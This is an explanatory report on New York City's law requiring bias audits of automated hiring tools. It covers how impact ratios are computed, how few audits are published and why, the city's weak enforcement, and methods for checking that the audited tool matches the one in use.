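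The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the ratio compares selection rates, as in the hiring example. If the tool gives scores, the auditor works out each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants, and divides it by the highest group's rate. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and does not have to look at age or disability.

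The law sets no failing ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that the law requires no action after a poor result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Auditors do not count as independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, have an employment relationship with the employer or developer, or have a direct or material financial interest in either. The employer or developer can still choose the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

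Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. It does if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. If no recruiter reads the 744 applications that the invented tool rejects, the law applies. If recruiters read every application and give the score the same weight as a work sample and their own opinion, the law may not apply, even though the score could still determine the outcome in many cases. An outsider can't see how an employer uses the score.

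Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation. The penalty is up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, which adds up to roughly $125,000 to $374,000 over 250 working days. That would give a small firm a strong incentive to get an audit if it expected the city to find out.

### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers during the law's first months and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no tool of the kind it covers, or decided that their tool fell outside its definition.

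*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a later search that found more reports, but not many. The researchers searched on and off for about 18 months and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

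The published reports may overrepresent good results, because an employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. Nobody can therefore tell from the published ratios how hiring tools perform in general.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file audits with the enforcing agency, which would keep all of them, old and new, on one public page. This would stop reports from disappearing but wouldn't reveal employers that never file. To find those employers, the city could require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement of which tools it uses and why the law doesn't cover those tools. Many firms with nothing to report would have to fill in a form, and some might lie, but the city would have a statement to check.

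### Four ratios for one tool

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. Auditors said they had trouble getting data, and worried that the unclear terms would let bad actors pick favourable results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software for these audits at the audit firm Eticas, also report problems with unreliable data in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

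Even an honest auditor can get very different ratios for the same tool. The first row of the table is the familiar hiring example, and the others add invented details.

| What the auditor calculates | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate at this employer | 40% | 28% | 0.70 |
| Scoring rate at this employer, if 515 people from A and 85 from B score above the median | 51.5% | 42.5% | 0.83 |
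| Selection rate after adding a second employer, where the tool selected 400 of 1,000 applicants from each group | 40% | 38% | 0.95 |
| Selection rate at this employer, if another 50 applicants did not state their group | 40% | 22% to 42% | 0.56 to 1.06 |

The scoring rate looks better because it compares how many people from each group are in the top half. This employer interviews only the top 38%, where B does worse.

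Pooling data also hides the gap. The city lets auditors merge records from several employers and several kinds of job, as long as the employer relying on the audit contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that employment standards already treat each position separately. With pooled data, the invented employer could truthfully publish a ratio of 0.95 while its own was 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses.

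The last row allows for all 50 of the unknown applicants being from B, with the tool having selected none of them or all of them. With *s* people selected out of *n* known applicants from a group, and *x* applicants of unknown group, the group's selection rate lies between these limits:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues applied this formula to the published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios they could test might have been below four-fifths. But it is unlikely that all the people with missing data belonged to one group, and when the researchers assumed that these people had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. The city doesn't let auditors estimate people's groups from other information, as researchers did in a study of US tax audits, so auditors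 can't fill in the missing data that way.

Some of the evidence didn't describe how the tool was really used. The rules allow test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of reports used it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, the data gave every group the same selection rate. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues also couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether changes between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants.

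### What a ratio can tell each reader

An applicant from B who reads that the ratio is 0.70 learns that the tool selected people from B less often than people from A, but she can't tell from the ratio whether she should have been rejected, or whether qualified people from B were selected less often than qualified people from A.

An employer that finds a low ratio among its own applicants has reason to look into how the rejected people would have performed. A high ratio doesn't show that the tool is fair. Suppose the tool had selected 50 qualified and 30 unqualified people from B. The selection rate would be 40% in both groups and the ratio would be 1.00, but the tool would still reject half of the qualified people from B, compared with 30% of those from A.

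A regulator can use ratios to decide whom to investigate first, but also needs the counts behind them. In the city's own worked example, Native American and Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90.

### How well the city checked

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, of the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached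 the enforcing agency.

The 17 possible violations were not proven. All 32 companies had also published an audit, so the comparison shows how superficial the city's review was but doesn't show how many employers break the law.

The agency had relied mainly on complaints. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But applicants who get no notice may not know that a tool screened them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply.

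Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of the city's response in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to study why complaints were rare, set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, or investigate all the potential violations. The agency said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although it had done little to look for it.

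The rules do not appear to have changed in 2026. The official page on the law, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists only the rule enforced since July 2023. A bill to create an AI oversight office inside the agency went to a council committee in May, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026).

Enforcement could still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In Connecticut, by contrast, employers will have to notify people about such tools from October 2027 but won't need an audit, as Cunningham and Witt explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

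### Choosing the cases and checking the records

If the developer picks the records for an audit, the auditor can't tell what is missing. Auditors can check for missing records by starting from a list that doesn't come from the tool, such as the confirmation emails that the employer's website sends to applicants. They pick names from that list at random and look for each one in the tool's log. If 5% of applications are missing from the log, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

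The auditor should then compare the published figures with the operational records. If the summary lists 456 people as selected, the log should contain 456 selections, and the employer's calendar should contain interviews that match the recruiters' decisions. The auditor can also test the log by rerunning stored applications, as the employer can do to detect updates. If the new decisions differ from the logged ones by more than usual, either the log is wrong or the tool has changed.

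This takes perhaps a few days of staff time, but it requires cooperation from both the employer and the developer, and lawful access to personal data. It also works only if nobody has rewritten the records. The developer can make later changes detectable by sending the auditor a daily code computed from every entry so far, but this wouldn't reveal entries that were false from the start.

### Matching the audited version to the one in use

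The codes just described are called hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash. At the end of an audit, the auditor can record the hashes of the model, the filters and the settings, including the cut-off. An employer that runs the tool on its own computers can then check in seconds whether its copy has the same hashes.

If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the employer has to trust the developer about which files are running. Some processors can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded, which is stronger evidence. But the employer then has to trust the processor's maker, and researchers have broken such protections before. The developer may also have to move the tool to different servers to use these processors.

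Even a harmless update changes the hash, so the auditor and the developer need to agree in advance which changes require a full new audit and which need only a short retest. If a developer retrains a model every day, a yearly audit can cover only the training method and the tests that each new version must pass. A matching hash shows that the tool is unchanged, but the tool may work less well on this year's applicants.

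### Repeat tests without notice

An auditor can also send applications through the ordinary channel at times the developer doesn't know. If the tool would now decide 5% of the audited applications differently, resubmitting 60 chosen at random from all the audited applications has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one change. Some of the applications should be new, in case the developer recognises the old ones. These tests also make it harder for the developer to prepare special answers for an audit. In the experiment on substituted answers, auditors who had only the tool's decisions could not detect such answers.

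The employer has to agree to such tests when it signs the audit contract, without learning the dates, and someone has to remove the invented applicants before recruiters invite them. The auditor can't hide many invented applications among a small employer's real ones. Measuring a gap of a few points took 1,000 pairs in the earlier example, and those 2,000 applications would outnumber the employer's 1,200 real ones. The auditor could hide them more easily among the applications received by all the developer's customers, but that would test the developer's service, not this employer's cut-off.

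### Cryptographic proofs

A developer that refuses to show anyone its model can still prove some facts about it. The technique is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For the hiring tool, it could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights and a secret random number. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't later pretend that it belongs to a different model.
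2. The auditor supplies a set of applications, and the two sides agree on an exact claim, such as "at a cut-off of 0.60, the impact ratio on these applications is at least 0.80".
3. The developer turns the whole calculation, from the applications to the ratio, into a long series of equations. It then produces a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy every equation.
4. The auditor checks the proof with a short calculation. If the claim is false, the chance of producing a proof that passes is negligible.
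5. When the tool is in use, the developer can prove in the same way that a particular decision came from the committed model. The auditor can ask for these proofs for a random sample of decisions.

The last step links the audited model to the one in use, which an ordinary audit report can't do. But generating a proof can take thousands of times as much computing as running the model, so the method suits small models much better than large language models. In *OATH* (2024), Olive Franzese and colleagues describe a system that reduces this burden by answering customers at nearly normal speed and leaving most of the proving for a later audit.

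The proof covers only the calculation. A developer could prove that the pooled ratio is 0.95, and the employer's own ratio would still be 0.70. The proof also doesn't establish that the applications are realistic, that people are assigned to the correct groups or that the managers' ratings were fair. If a filter discards applications before they reach the model, or recruiters overrule the model afterwards, the proof leaves out those steps unless the claim includes them. An auditor still has to choose the data and the measure.

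### Stating the access behind a result

An auditor can disclose its access and methods in an audit card, a short statement that accompanies an evaluation and covers six subjects. Leon Staufer and colleagues, who proposed these cards in 2025, found that most existing reports on AI evaluations left out important facts, such as conflicts of interest and the access the evaluators had. Model cards have similar gaps. An audit card for the hiring tool might look like this:

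| Subject | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who the auditor is | A firm that the developer chose and paid, with no other business from it |
| Scope | Version 1.1 at a cut-off of 0.60, for office jobs at one employer; recruiters' decisions not included |
| Method | Selection rates for all of last year's applicants; true positive rates estimated from interviews with 120 rejected applicants |
| Access | Queries, scores and logs; the developer refused to share the labelling instructions |
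| Integrity of the process | The auditor drew the samples; the developer knew the test dates and could comment on the draft but not change it |
| Review | A second auditor recalculated the results from the same records |

The card would take an auditor a few hours to write. It would have exposed many of the weaknesses in New York's reports, such as pooled data and missing versions, without access to the tools. But auditors write their own cards, and a reader can't check most entries.
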